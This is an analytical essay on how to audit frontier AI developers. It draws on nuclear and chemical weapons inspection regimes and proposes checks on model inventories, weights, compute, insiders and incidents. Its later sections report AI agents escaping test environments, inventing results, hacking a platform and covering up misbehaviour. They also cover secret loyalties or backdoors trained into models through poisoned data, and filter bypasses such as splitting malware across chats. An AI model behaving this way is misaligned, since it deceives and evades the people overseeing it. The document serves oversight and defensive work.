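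Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that none of this proves Iran has diverted anything. Grossi has seen no sign that Iran is rebuilding the damaged plants. The 440.9 kg may still be where it was in June 2025, or some of it may be under rubble.

The mandate at least keeps a lack of findings from being mistaken for a clean result. Under INFCIRC/153, the Board can act if the agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, so inspectors don't have to prove that a state took the material. The Board used its power to refer Iran to the Security Council, but inspectors still can't enter the tunnels.

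## Chemical weapons inspections, and which lessons carry over to AI

Many of the chemicals that can kill people are also used to make plastics and ink or to treat water. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, therefore had to ban the weapons without banning the chemical industry. AI auditors have a similar difficulty, because the same model can help with a vaccine or a poison, sometimes in answer to nearly the same question.

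The Chemical Weapons Convention counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out that this test covers even chemicals that nobody has invented yet. No instrument can measure intent, so routine inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) work from lists of chemicals. None of the lists includes chlorine, which water companies buy by the tonne and Syrian forces have used as a weapon.

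### Routine visits and challenge inspections

Member states must declare industrial sites that handle listed chemicals above set amounts, and the OPCW inspects some of those sites each year to check the declarations. Every declared site with chemicals from the most dangerous list is open to inspection. For the third list, which includes common industrial chemicals, the inspection threshold is 200 tonnes a year, according to Singapore Customs. It describes the inspections as "co-operative events" that are not investigative, which makes them much closer to a compliance audit than to a search for hidden weapons.

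Trapp explains that spot checks, chosen partly by risk, suit chemistry better than the strict accountancy that the IAEA uses for nuclear material, so inspectors don't try to account for every kilogram. The main exception is declared weapons, which inspectors track systematically until the owner has destroyed them.

Under the treaty, a member state that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection at any location in that state. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, vote to stop it. Nationals of the accusing and accused countries may not serve on the inspection team.

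*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the treaty's rules. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its point of entry to the country. The state can then dispute the site's boundary, and it has up to 108 hours after the team's arrival to let the inspectors in. With the minimum notice, that adds up to five days, long enough to move a lot of equipment. The treaty partly makes up for this with exit monitoring. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Once inspectors reach the site, they can watch the exits and check departing vehicles while the dispute continues, but they may not search people or private cars as they leave.

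Inside the site, "managed access" lets the state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a share of the buildings, which they choose at random. But if it hides something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that what it hid is irrelevant to the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

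### The inspection that nobody requests

*For the Sake of All Mankind* (Galvis 2025), a Princeton thesis, reports that no state had used a challenge inspection by April 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect. States have often suspected violations. The United States, for example, repeatedly accused Iran in the treaty's early years but didn't ask for an inspection. The OPCW has prepared for one, and in 2003 its members asked it to maintain "a high standard of readiness" (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2022).

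Trapp's explanation is mostly political. Member states seem to have feared the risks of a formal accusation, and a failed inspection could have discredited the procedure. For its first 15 years, the Executive Council decided almost everything by consensus and tended to put off whatever it couldn't agree on. Because the procedure has gone unused for so long, any request also looks more dramatic, as with the IAEA's special inspections.

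Better wording would probably not have helped. In 2013 the Council instructed the OPCW to inspect any site that a member state identified as part of Syria's weapons programme, unless the director general considered it unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The Council couldn't block these inspections, so the power was stronger than the one to request an ordinary challenge inspection. Trapp found that no state had used this power either.

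The OPCW can't start a challenge inspection itself. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias, then director general, said of alleged chemical attacks in Sudan that the inspectorate had "no authority to act on its own initiative" there. An AI auditor would risk the same problem if its mandate let only a rival company or a government minister trigger a search. The auditor should be able to start one itself, preferably when one of the red flags listed in the mandate appears.

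### Syria destroyed what it had declared

Syria joined the convention in autumn 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and Western threats of military strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, says the programme was thought to be gone by 2016.

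Syria's declaration left out a large part of its chemical weapons programme. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to resolve the gaps and a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether reported chemical attacks had happened. Both worked with the Syrian government's consent, and Trapp notes that member states never negotiated terms of reference for them. This arrangement let the teams start quickly, but it made them dependent on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and easier to accuse of bias.

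The OPCW reported 26 issues with Syria's declaration, and Syria and the inspectors have resolved seven. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. After 12 years of work, the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete", according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The assessment team didn't find the missing weapons while Assad was in power but, to its credit, never approved the declaration. An AI auditor that depended on the company it was auditing for next year's contract would find it much harder to withhold approval for that long.

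The Fact-Finding Mission could establish that an attack had taken place, but it was not tasked with naming the attacker. A joint UN–OPCW body named attackers from 2015 until Russian vetoes ended its mandate. In 2018 member states voted to give the OPCW its own attribution team for Syria, and by January 2026 that team had identified those responsible for seven attacks. Trapp writes that the Executive Council's unity broke down once investigators began to blame Syrian forces.

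An AI mandate should probably separate these jobs too. The auditor can establish that a team ran an undeclared model, and a regulator can decide who broke the law. Engineers are more likely to talk to an auditor who isn't building a case against them.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW back. Arias visited Damascus two months later, and the OPCW spoke of moving on from "11 years of obstruction", according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025).

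The inspectors learned that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 declared ones may have had a role in the programme. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 of the additional sites, interviewed former weapons experts and received tens of thousands of pages of documents. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

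In June, Syria added a production facility, two storage sites, some empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents to its declaration. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first time it had done so for chemical munitions in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). The bombs were empty, and the search continues. Sabrina Dallafior, who now heads the OPCW, told member states in November that a team had just found what was probably more weapons equipment.

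Evidence can easily disappear even when the government is cooperating. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the Syrian authorities to leave them in place, but both sides postponed the inspectors' visit because the area wasn't safe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the inspectors found parts that may have come from the cylinders.

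In July 2026 the Executive Council restored the voting and other rights that Syria had lost in 2021, although most of the 26 issues remained open. Defence24 sensibly describes the decision as a recognition of progress rather than a certificate of disarmament. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he doubted the declaration would ever be 100% accurate.

Inspectors in Syria had much the same treaty powers before and after Assad's government fell in December 2024, but the new government let them in, insiders talked and officials handed over the files. The United States (2025) regretted that other countries had tolerated Assad's "facade of engagement for a decade". An AI auditor can't wait for a takeover or a bankruptcy, the nearest things a company has to a change of regime. It needs a safe way for staff to talk to it and a right to the files from the start.

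### What an AI inspector could count

Research on verifying AI agreements is mostly about treaties between governments, and it focuses on chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make and which need large buildings and a lot of electricity. Inspectors can count the chips, and can tell if one has been stolen because its slot is empty.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one of the first detailed systems for inspecting AI training. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory, and inspectors would later collect the fingerprints from a sample of chips. The developer would have to produce a record of the training run behind each fingerprint, and inspectors could rerun parts of the training to check the record. If a fingerprint matched no declared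 run, inspectors would have found a secret one. Authorities would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect forbidden training or hidden data centres. Five need little or no access to the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two would have chips report their location or activity.

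*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers the use of models as well as their training. It proposes six layers of checks. Some are built into chips, some use separate devices such as network taps and power sensors, and others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are largely independent, so if a cheat defeated one, another could still catch them. Many of the devices had not yet been built or tested under attack when the paper came out, so an auditor with a contract for 2028 can't count on having all of them.

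A company is in some ways easier to inspect than a country. A court can order it to hand over records, and its chip suppliers, cloud providers and electricity companies hold records that it can't alter. Where the audit is compulsory, a company also can't end it by withdrawing, as a country can by leaving a treaty. But an AI developer may choose and pay its own inspector, while the OPCW keeps nationals of the inspected country off a challenge inspection.

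| Inspection practice | Closest AI version | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | List of chips, models and computing jobs | Yes, but a list of weights can't reveal copies |
| Routine visit | Scheduled audit, with records kept between visits | With changes |
| Inspection on suspicion | Search that the auditor can start, with an immediate ban on deletion | With changes |
| Managed access | Checks that reveal the answer but not the secret | Yes, with one exception |
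| Tamper evidence | Seals on hardware, fingerprints of models and logs | With changes |
| Quantified goals | Chance of detecting undeclared computing above a set size | With changes for computing; fails for weights and most misuse |

### Copied weights leave no shortfall

Nuclear-style accounting works by checking for missing material, such as 8 kg of stolen plutonium. It fails for model weights because a developer whose model is copied still has everything it had before. A single copy is enough to do the damage, and it is easy to carry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive the size of a matchbox. An auditor therefore has to examine who could read the weights and whether any copies left the building.

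Chips can be counted, but they aren't used up. Larkfield, the invented developer with a secret client, could show an auditor all 100,000 of its chips every day and still let one team use them for the client at night. A useful declaration must therefore cover how the chips were used as well as how many there are.

The auditor also needs evidence from someone other than the developer that the developer's disclosures are complete. In Syria, inspectors verified the destruction of every production facility on the list they were given, but the list was incomplete. A chip maker's sales records or a data centre's electricity bills could reveal a site the developer left out, though not which model ran there.

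### Telling harmful work from ordinary work

Harmful and ordinary work can also look identical in chip records. A model that searches for security holes does much the same calculations whether its user wants to fix them or exploit them.

An AI mandate can borrow from both treaties. The nuclear rule is better for diversion, because an auditor could report that 2,000 chips ran undeclared work for a month and leave the developer to explain it. But misuse usually happens on declared systems, so the auditor has to consider purpose. The chemical treaty's test of whether the types and quantities of chemicals fit their stated purpose is a good start.

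Suppose a researcher says she is testing whether a model refuses dangerous questions about toxins. A few hundred questions and a record of the refusals would fit that purpose, but thousands of detailed production recipes, generated with the safeguards off and copied to a private folder, would not. Comparing her activity with her stated purpose gives the auditor something to check other than her word, though it will miss small-scale misuse, since one good answer could be enough for a poisoner.

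### Visits and seals for a system that changes weekly

OPCW inspectors use routine visits partly to establish a baseline for later ones, which works because a chemical plant changes slowly. An AI developer might update a model every week and its filters every day, so the findings from an annual visit could soon be out of date.

Routine visits are still worth having, but the auditor should spend much of each visit on what has happened since the last one. The auditor should check how the developer approves changes, pick some changes at random, and find out whether anyone repeated the safety tests that those changes made obsolete.

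Digital fingerprints make this easier, and in one respect they are better than a metal seal. Changing even one number in a model's weights changes its fingerprint, so an auditor can tell whether customers are getting exactly the version the evaluators tested. Fingerprints are less useful when a model is updated often, because each update produces a new fingerprint and the auditor still has to find out whether the change mattered. A fingerprint also can't show that someone has copied the model.

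Logs have a different weakness, which is that a developer that controls the software can write a false entry and then preserve it perfectly. This is why Shavit wanted the chips themselves to keep the record, and why devices outside the developer's control are attractive. Until such devices are available, ordinary seals and cameras on server racks and network cables can partly substitute for them.

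### Searching before the evidence disappears

Chemical evidence can last for years. In August 2025 the OPCW took samples from decaying barrels buried in Syria, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. By contrast, an engineer can delete an AI model and its logs in minutes, and the deletion may leave no trace.

Five days between notice and entry would therefore be far too long for an AI developer. The mandate should instead copy exit monitoring by securing the evidence before anyone argues about access. As soon as the auditor gives notice, the developer would have to stop deleting the relevant logs and models, and ideally an outside data centre or cloud provider would preserve its own copies. The lawyers could then spend a week negotiating the terms of the search without much harm. If someone had secured the 75 cylinders near Aleppo in August 2025,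 the five-month delay would have mattered much less.

Managed access may be the treaty's most useful idea for AI, and it carries over almost unchanged. A developer has good reasons to hide its training methods from an auditor who may work for a competitor next year. The developer could let the auditor choose a past computing job at random and rerun part of it on a secured machine that shows only whether the result matches the log. The Illinois act lets developers restrict copying and note-taking. It would be better if it also required them to offer other proof whenever a restriction hinders the audit.

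The exception is the rule that lets the inspected party log off its computers. This protects unrelated secrets at a chemical plant, but it would keep an AI auditor from seeing most of the evidence, which is on the developer's computers.

### Which goals can have numbers

The IAEA has used 8 kg as its significant quantity of plutonium for decades, because the physics of plutonium doesn't change. A threshold for computing power goes out of date, since better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. A regulator could still set a goal, such as a 90% chance of detecting any undeclared computing job above a certain size within a month, and lower that size as training methods improve.

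Model weights have no threshold comparable to 8 kg, because one stolen copy is already too many. Misuse has no such threshold either, because the harm depends on what the model produced, not how long it ran. For both, the regulator can only set numbers for the controls, such as how many staged attempts to copy the weights the company's security team must catch.

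## What to verify at an AI developer

A mandate to "audit the company's safety" leaves the auditor free to check whatever is easiest. To prevent that, the mandate should list the items to verify. For each item, it should name the company's claim, the record that ought to support it, and a test that doesn't depend on the company's word. It should also state what remains unproved if the test finds nothing wrong.

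### Four ways to audit the wrong thing

The list has to cover the whole company, because an auditor can examine one part correctly and still be wrong about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four kinds.

"Portfolio blindness" comes from auditing only a developer's best-known or best-behaved system. A developer might have a public chatbot that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses and a version of the same model, adapted for a drug company, that answers freely. An auditor who tests only the chatbot will correctly report that it refuses but miss the version that answers. Developers also keep research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions, and some have placed copies of their weights in a customer's data centre.

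"Configuration drift" happens when the company changes the settings around a model after the audit. Suppose an auditor tests a model that can only chat in March, and in April the company lets it browse the web and run code. The weights are the same, but the March result no longer describes what customers are using. Loosening a filter or rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions the company gives the model before each conversation) can have the same effect.

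Safe parts can make an unsafe whole, a problem called "non-compositional safety". For example, a model might refuse to write a piece of malware but write twelve harmless-looking fragments of it in twelve separate chats, and another program could then join them together. An auditor who assesses the model alone can also be too harsh, since a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

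"Boundary mismatch" means a company guards its product well and its laboratory badly. Customers might face usage limits and constant monitoring while 600 employees can read the weights. A thief who copies the weights bypasses the product's defences. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

An audit of one model is useful if people read it as only that, but customers and regulators have to decide whether to trust the company, so they will tend to read it as a verdict on the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has moved toward assessing whole companies. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI "for each company as an entity".

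A company-wide audit may cover so much that the auditor examines nothing properly. Brundage and colleagues also concede that nobody yet has a standard method for combining findings about models, chips and management into an overall assessment of risk. Until someone develops one, a separate result for each item is more useful to readers than a single grade.

### Ten items

| Item | Company's claim | Record behind it | Independent test | What a clean result leaves unproved |
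|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model inventory | "This list has every model we run" | Model register, storage records | Search storage and servers for unlisted weights | Models kept outside the company's systems |
| Deployed version | "Customers get the version we tested" | Fingerprints of approved versions, release logs | Check fingerprints on live servers; question the model through ordinary accounts | What ran between checks |
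| Danger evaluations | "The model is below our danger threshold" | Every test run, including discarded ones | Repeat borderline tests; run tests the company hasn't seen | Abilities that no tester managed to draw out |
| Misuse safeguards | "Our filters stop dangerous requests" | Filter settings, known bypasses, repair dates | Hired attackers, working against the full product | Attacks that nobody tried |
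| Abuse detection | "We find and ban abusive customers" | Alerts, reviews, bans | Planted customers | Abuse unlike the planted cases |
| Insider use | "Staff use our models only for approved work" | Access lists, internal usage logs | A planted insider; a search for accounts that can switch off logging | Collusion, and misuse on a small scale |
| Custody of weights | "Nobody has taken a copy" | Access logs, list of authorised copies | Staged theft of a dummy file | Theft that bypassed the logs or came before them |
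| Computing power | "These jobs account for our chips" | Job logs, budgets | Comparison with chip, electricity and supplier records | The real purpose of a declared job; chips unknown to the auditor |
| Incidents | "We have recorded every serious incident" | Incident register | Trace raw alerts and staff reports to the register | Incidents that raised no alert |
| Overrides | "Safety staff can stop a release" | Approvals, exceptions, minutes | Reconstruct past disputes; attempt a release without the second approval | Informal pressure, and the next decision |

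Companies already make public claims about some of these items. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies, whose shared elements include danger thresholds, security for weights and safeguards on released models. But a company may never have claimed that its list of models is complete or that it can account for its chips. The mandate should require it to make these claims in writing, because otherwise the auditor has no claim to contradict.

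### Producing facts and judging evidence

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. A hacker hired to try to break into a developer's network generates a fact. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, because it judged whether the company's own material supported its conclusions. He finds it odd that people conflate the two so often, and names Brundage and colleagues' paper as an example.

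He separates them because the skills are very different and he doesn't see much benefit in having the hackers work for the organisation that makes the overall assessment. He also suspects that during the most dangerous period of AI development, outsiders should generate only a small part of the relevant facts and the company should report the rest.

He is probably right about the proportion, because a large developer runs far more tests than any auditor could repeat. But the mandate then has to specify which facts the auditor must produce independently, or a company will naturally offer the ones it is least worried about. An auditor should produce a fact independently when the company has a motive to slant it or may not know it. So the auditor needs to produce some of the facts every time for seven of the ten items: the inventory, the deployed version, misuse safeguards, abuse detection,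 insider use, custody of weights, and computing power.

An auditor verifies incidents and overrides mostly by analyzing evidence, because it can only reconstruct past events from documents and what people say. Danger evaluations require both analyzing evidence and running tests: the auditor reads all the company's results, judges whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, and then repeats a few or adds new ones.

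In its guidance on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, similarly distinguishes confirming the developer's work from testing the model with the assessor's own methods. It also warns that documents describe how a company intended a system to work, which may differ from how it works under stress. An auditor whose mandate requires only a "review" can fulfill it by reading documents alone.

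### Which models exist, and which one customers get

The inventory is hard to define because training a model produces hundreds or thousands of saved versions, and customers can create many more by adapting a model to their own data. Listing them all would make the important ones hard to find. A workable rule is to list every version that anyone has used for real work, with a separate entry whenever the safeguards differ. The company could then group thousands of routine customer versions into one entry, but a version with its filters off would need its own.

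An auditor can compare digital fingerprints to check that customers get the approved version of a model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that developers regularly check that the models they are running match the fingerprints of approved ones, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces. They point out that an attacker could swap the system prompt without changing the weights. The fingerprint should therefore cover the prompt, filters and other settings as well as the weights.

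An auditor can also test the model from outside by sending it questions through an ordinary account and comparing its answers with those of a reference copy. Researchers developed these methods mainly to catch companies that resell access to other firms' models but serve a different model from the one they advertise. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that asks about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where each model has its own consistent pattern of answers. In an audit of 28 reseller endpoints (the addresses where customers send requests), 7 gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the endpoints serving Llama, Meta's open model, deviated from the original weights.

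These figures show that customers can't easily tell which model they are getting. They don't measure how often frontier developers switch models. A reseller can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper model, and the developer of the expensive one may have no part in it.

Outside tests can mistake honest changes for cheating, though. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a provider can run the right model in a different set-up from the auditor's, and a test that allows only one set-up will wrongly flag it. *CertClaim* (2026) makes the same criticism of several existing methods, including KBF, although KBF's own tests held up when the researchers changed the software around the model. Cheating on only some requests is harder to catch. If a provider sends one request in 20 to a cheaper model, an auditor who asks 100 questions will get only about five answers from that model.

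An auditor with access to the developer's servers should use fingerprints as the main test and check the results by asking the model questions through ordinary accounts. Someone who controls the servers could show the auditor one machine and serve customers from another, and the questions would give the auditor a chance of noticing.

### Danger tests and filters

Outsiders have the most experience with danger evaluations. The auditor should first ask for the results of every run of every test, because a company that ran a test five times can publish only the most reassuring result. The Frontier Model Forum suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repetition can uncover scoring errors or a model that behaves differently after a small change in wording.

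A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. The forum gives the example of a biology test that measures what a model knows about disease-causing organisms rather than whether it could help someone make a weapon. An auditor needs a biologist to spot this problem, because rerunning the test won't reveal it.

The auditor should also use questions the developer has never seen, since the developer could otherwise train its model to do well on the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage leads, in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts. Google DeepMind's staff expect that protection to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

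The auditor should test the filters by hiring people skilled at bypassing them to attack the product as customers use it, with its tools and memory switched on. The developer's list of known bypasses is also worth reading. If the developer learned of a bypass in February and fixed it in August, customers could have used it for six months, whatever the filter scored in the annual test.

If the attackers fail to get past the safeguards, the auditor can report how many people tried, for how long and with what methods. This is more useful than "we found the safeguards effective", because readers can judge whether, for example, three people working for a week resemble the attackers they fear.

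### Planted customers

A developer's count of the abusive customers it has banned leaves out the ones it missed. An auditor can estimate how many it missed with a planted-case test. The auditor opens accounts, uses them as an abusive customer would, and counts how many the developer catches.

Banerjee and Aarne propose "canary testing" for the filters that clean training data. The developer plants samples that it knows to be malicious, and if they get through, someone may have tampered with the filter. Airport security has used planted cases for much longer. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover US government testers had got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that a count of confiscated weapons could not have revealed.

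Suppose an auditor plants 40 abusive accounts and 40 innocent ones. Some abusive accounts make an obviously forbidden request on their first day. Others spread the work over several weeks, divide it among several accounts or go through a reseller. The innocent accounts behave like toxicology students and security teachers, whose questions can sound alarming. If the company bans 30 of the abusive accounts and two of the innocent ones, its monitoring is reasonably good, but if it bans 30 of each, it is probably reacting to alarming words.

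The missed accounts are the most useful part of the result because the company can learn from them what to fix, for example if seven of the ten went through resellers. The auditor should also record how long each ban took, since three weeks may be fast enough to ban a spammer but much too slow for someone planning an attack on a hospital's computers. It should also record whether reviewers noticed that several accounts belonged to one person, and whether anyone saw an alert and dismissed it.

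This test takes some care to run:

- The abuse team can't know about it, but one or two people elsewhere in the company should, so that nobody reports the auditor to the police.
- The auditor must not collect working instructions for a weapon along the way. The planted requests have to stop short of real danger, which makes the test less realistic for exactly the misuse that matters most.
- New accounts are easier to suspect than old ones, and a real criminal might take over an account with years of innocent history. The auditor should age some accounts before using them.
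- Some business customers have contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts. If monitoring is weaker there, some of the planted accounts should be there too.
- The auditor has to change the cases every year, or the company will get very good at catching the old ones.

Even a perfect score covers only the kinds of abuse that the auditor thought of.

### Employees with special access

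Customer monitoring doesn't protect against misuse by employees. An engineer who wants to sell access to the company's best model can do so without breaking into any system. Insider misuse can also look like ordinary work, because safety researchers need models without filters and engineers need to start large computing jobs.

The auditor can start with five lists: who can run a model without its safeguards, who can read the weights, who can start large jobs, who can change the training data, and who can switch off the logs. The company should be able to say why each person on a list has that access and when they last used it. People often keep their old permissions when they change teams, so the auditor will probably find some access that the company can't explain. Checking the lists and removing those permissions both take little effort.

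A better test is to plant an insider. With the board's consent and without the security team's knowledge, a staff volunteer spends a week using an internal model to do harmless work for an invented outside client. If no one has questioned the volunteer by the end of the week, the test shows that an employee could do the same for a real client.

The test should include an executive's account. According to Banerjee and Aarne, senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the reviews that are meant to catch them. The board or a regulator should approve the test, because a chief executive who had to approve it would know when to avoid misconduct. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about junior researchers, who work directly on the training data and weights and attract much less attention.

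The list of people who can switch off the logs matters most, because the reliability of every other record of insider use depends on who has that power. If an administrator can run the model and then delete the evidence, clean logs are weak evidence that no insider misused it. The mandate should require two people to approve any gap in logging, and the auditor should get an automatic notice whenever one occurs.

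Some insiders are now AI agents, which developers let write code and run experiments with many of the permissions that employees have. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes an analysis of whether a company's internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught. An auditor can put the agents on the same five lists as the staff and ask the same questions about each agent.

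### Hidden loyalties

An insider who controls training could do more than use a model without permission. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize power in an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Someone with AI systems that could do those jobs would no longer need their cooperation.

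They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace people with AI systems openly loyal to one leader. Someone at a developer could train a secret loyalty into a model. The model would pass its safety tests and act on the loyalty only after an army or ministry had started using it. Or a small group could keep the most powerful models to itself and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

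An audit mandate could adopt several of their proposals directly. They want auditors to look for secret loyalties in the models, training data and training code. Security should be strong enough to stop even senior executives from planting a loyalty or making unauthorised use of a model without guardrails. Developers should disclose what their models can do and how the company is using its computing power. They should also give several independent groups access to their most capable systems, so that no one has those abilities alone.

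It is doubtful that auditors can find a hidden loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to covertly favour one politician. They found that questioning the models revealed nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician the models favoured, but checking the training data did identify planted examples.

Checking a frontier model's training data would be much harder. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. An auditor who read a random sample from billions of documents would almost certainly miss them. Repeating the training to see whether it produces the same model doesn't work either, because two runs on the same data give slightly different models, and saving a full record of every step would take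 an enormous amount of storage.

The auditor's best chance of finding a hidden loyalty in a model is therefore to examine what people did. Somebody had to add the documents to the training data or change the training code, and the company should have a record of who did it, who approved it and whether a second person read it. Auditors are good at checking such records. They could still miss a loyalty if the second person was part of the plot, or if outsiders planted the documents on public websites, which they can do without touching the company's systems.

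Privacy is a serious objection to checking internal use. Someone has to look at what employees ask the models, and employees ask about illnesses, pay and difficult managers. A log meant to catch a rogue executive would also let that executive find out which employee had asked how to contact a regulator. One solution is to have software screen the logs, let the auditor read only what it flags, and give the company's management no access. Employees should know about the screening in advance. Screening would miss some quiet misuse, but if staff hate the system, they will use other tools that nobody logs.

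An audit firm has no special knowledge of coups, and it can't settle whether a model's praise for a politician comes from a secret loyalty or from the newspapers in its training data. Its mandate should therefore cover narrower questions, such as whether anyone gave a model undisclosed instructions or training that favour a particular person or organisation. An auditor should also not report only to the government, since Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of government as well as company executives, and such an auditor would be poor protection against the former.

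The auditor's mandate should include the checks on insiders even if a coup seems far-fetched, because reviewing the same logs and permissions would also expose an engineer who sells access to a criminal.

### Copies of the weights, and what the chips were doing

An auditor can find out how hard it would be to copy a model's weights, but can't prove that nobody has ever done it. The developer creates a dummy file of the same size, stores it under the same protection, and lets hired testers try to take it. They should try from several starting points, including a researcher's laptop, the backup system and, if the developer has sent weights to one, a customer's data centre. The auditor should record whether an alarm went off and whether anyone acted on it before the file had left.

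To check how a company used its computing power, the auditor compares the jobs the company declared with evidence of how busy its chips were. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a gap may mean the company is trying to mislead the auditor, or only that it understands its own operations poorly. The mandate should treat a gap as a finding in either case, because a developer that can't explain what a tenth of its chips did last month can't rule out that someone diverted them.

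The comparison shows that a job existed but reveals little about its purpose. A team could record secret work under a declared project called "model testing", and the totals would still match. The auditor therefore has to inspect some of the declared jobs and compare what ran with what the company said would run.

### Incidents that never reached the register

The auditor has to pick raw alerts, customer complaints and messages from staff, and check whether each one led to an entry in the incident register or to a documented reason for not making one. Checking the register's existing entries would probably show that they are accurate, but it would not reveal the missing ones, which are the problem.

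Serious incidents also need an explanation, and the company involved may not be the best judge of what went wrong. After OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or review the investigation whenever AI agents cause a serious incident (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR had already collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by large companies' agents, including escapes from test environments, invented results and actions against users' wishes.

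An AI system may also tamper with the evidence. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up misbehaviour, and urged companies to treat the tools that record AI activity as critical to security. METR also raised the possibility that a company trains away the visible signs of a problem without fixing it. In that case, a fall in incidents could be bad news. The auditor should ask what the company changed after each incident, and be more reassured if it fixed the cause than if the model only stopped showing the symptom.

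### Who can say no to the safety team

Almost every developer can produce a document that gives someone the power to stop a release, so the auditor needs to find out whether that person has ever used it. Useful cases are ones where safety staff objected, asked for more time or wanted another test. The auditor can read the messages from that week, interview people on both sides and work out who made the final decision.

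If the safety team has never objected to anything, the auditor can conclude very little from that, because every model may have been safe or people may have thought it unwise to raise questions.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people should have to authorise a release, and that the log should show who approved it, what testing took place and how the model was supposed to behave. An auditor can check whether the developer's systems enforce the approval rule by asking an engineer to attempt a harmless release with only one approval.

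Interviews work better when everyone gets comparable questions. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage and interview questions for each role. They tried both on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing. The method would need a lot of adapting for a frontier developer, where the pressure to release is far greater, but the chart is a good way to find decisions that nobody is responsible for.

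### The case for a shorter list

Ten items are a lot to ask, because there are few qualified auditors and each item takes engineers' time and exposes more secrets to outsiders. A long list can also make an important finding easy to miss. A regulator who receives 60 findings about expired permissions and late meeting minutes might overlook another about a stolen model.

Brundage and colleagues would expand the auditor's job further to cover accidents and social harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, as well as misuse and security. According to their comparison, the California and New York laws don't cover social harms at all.

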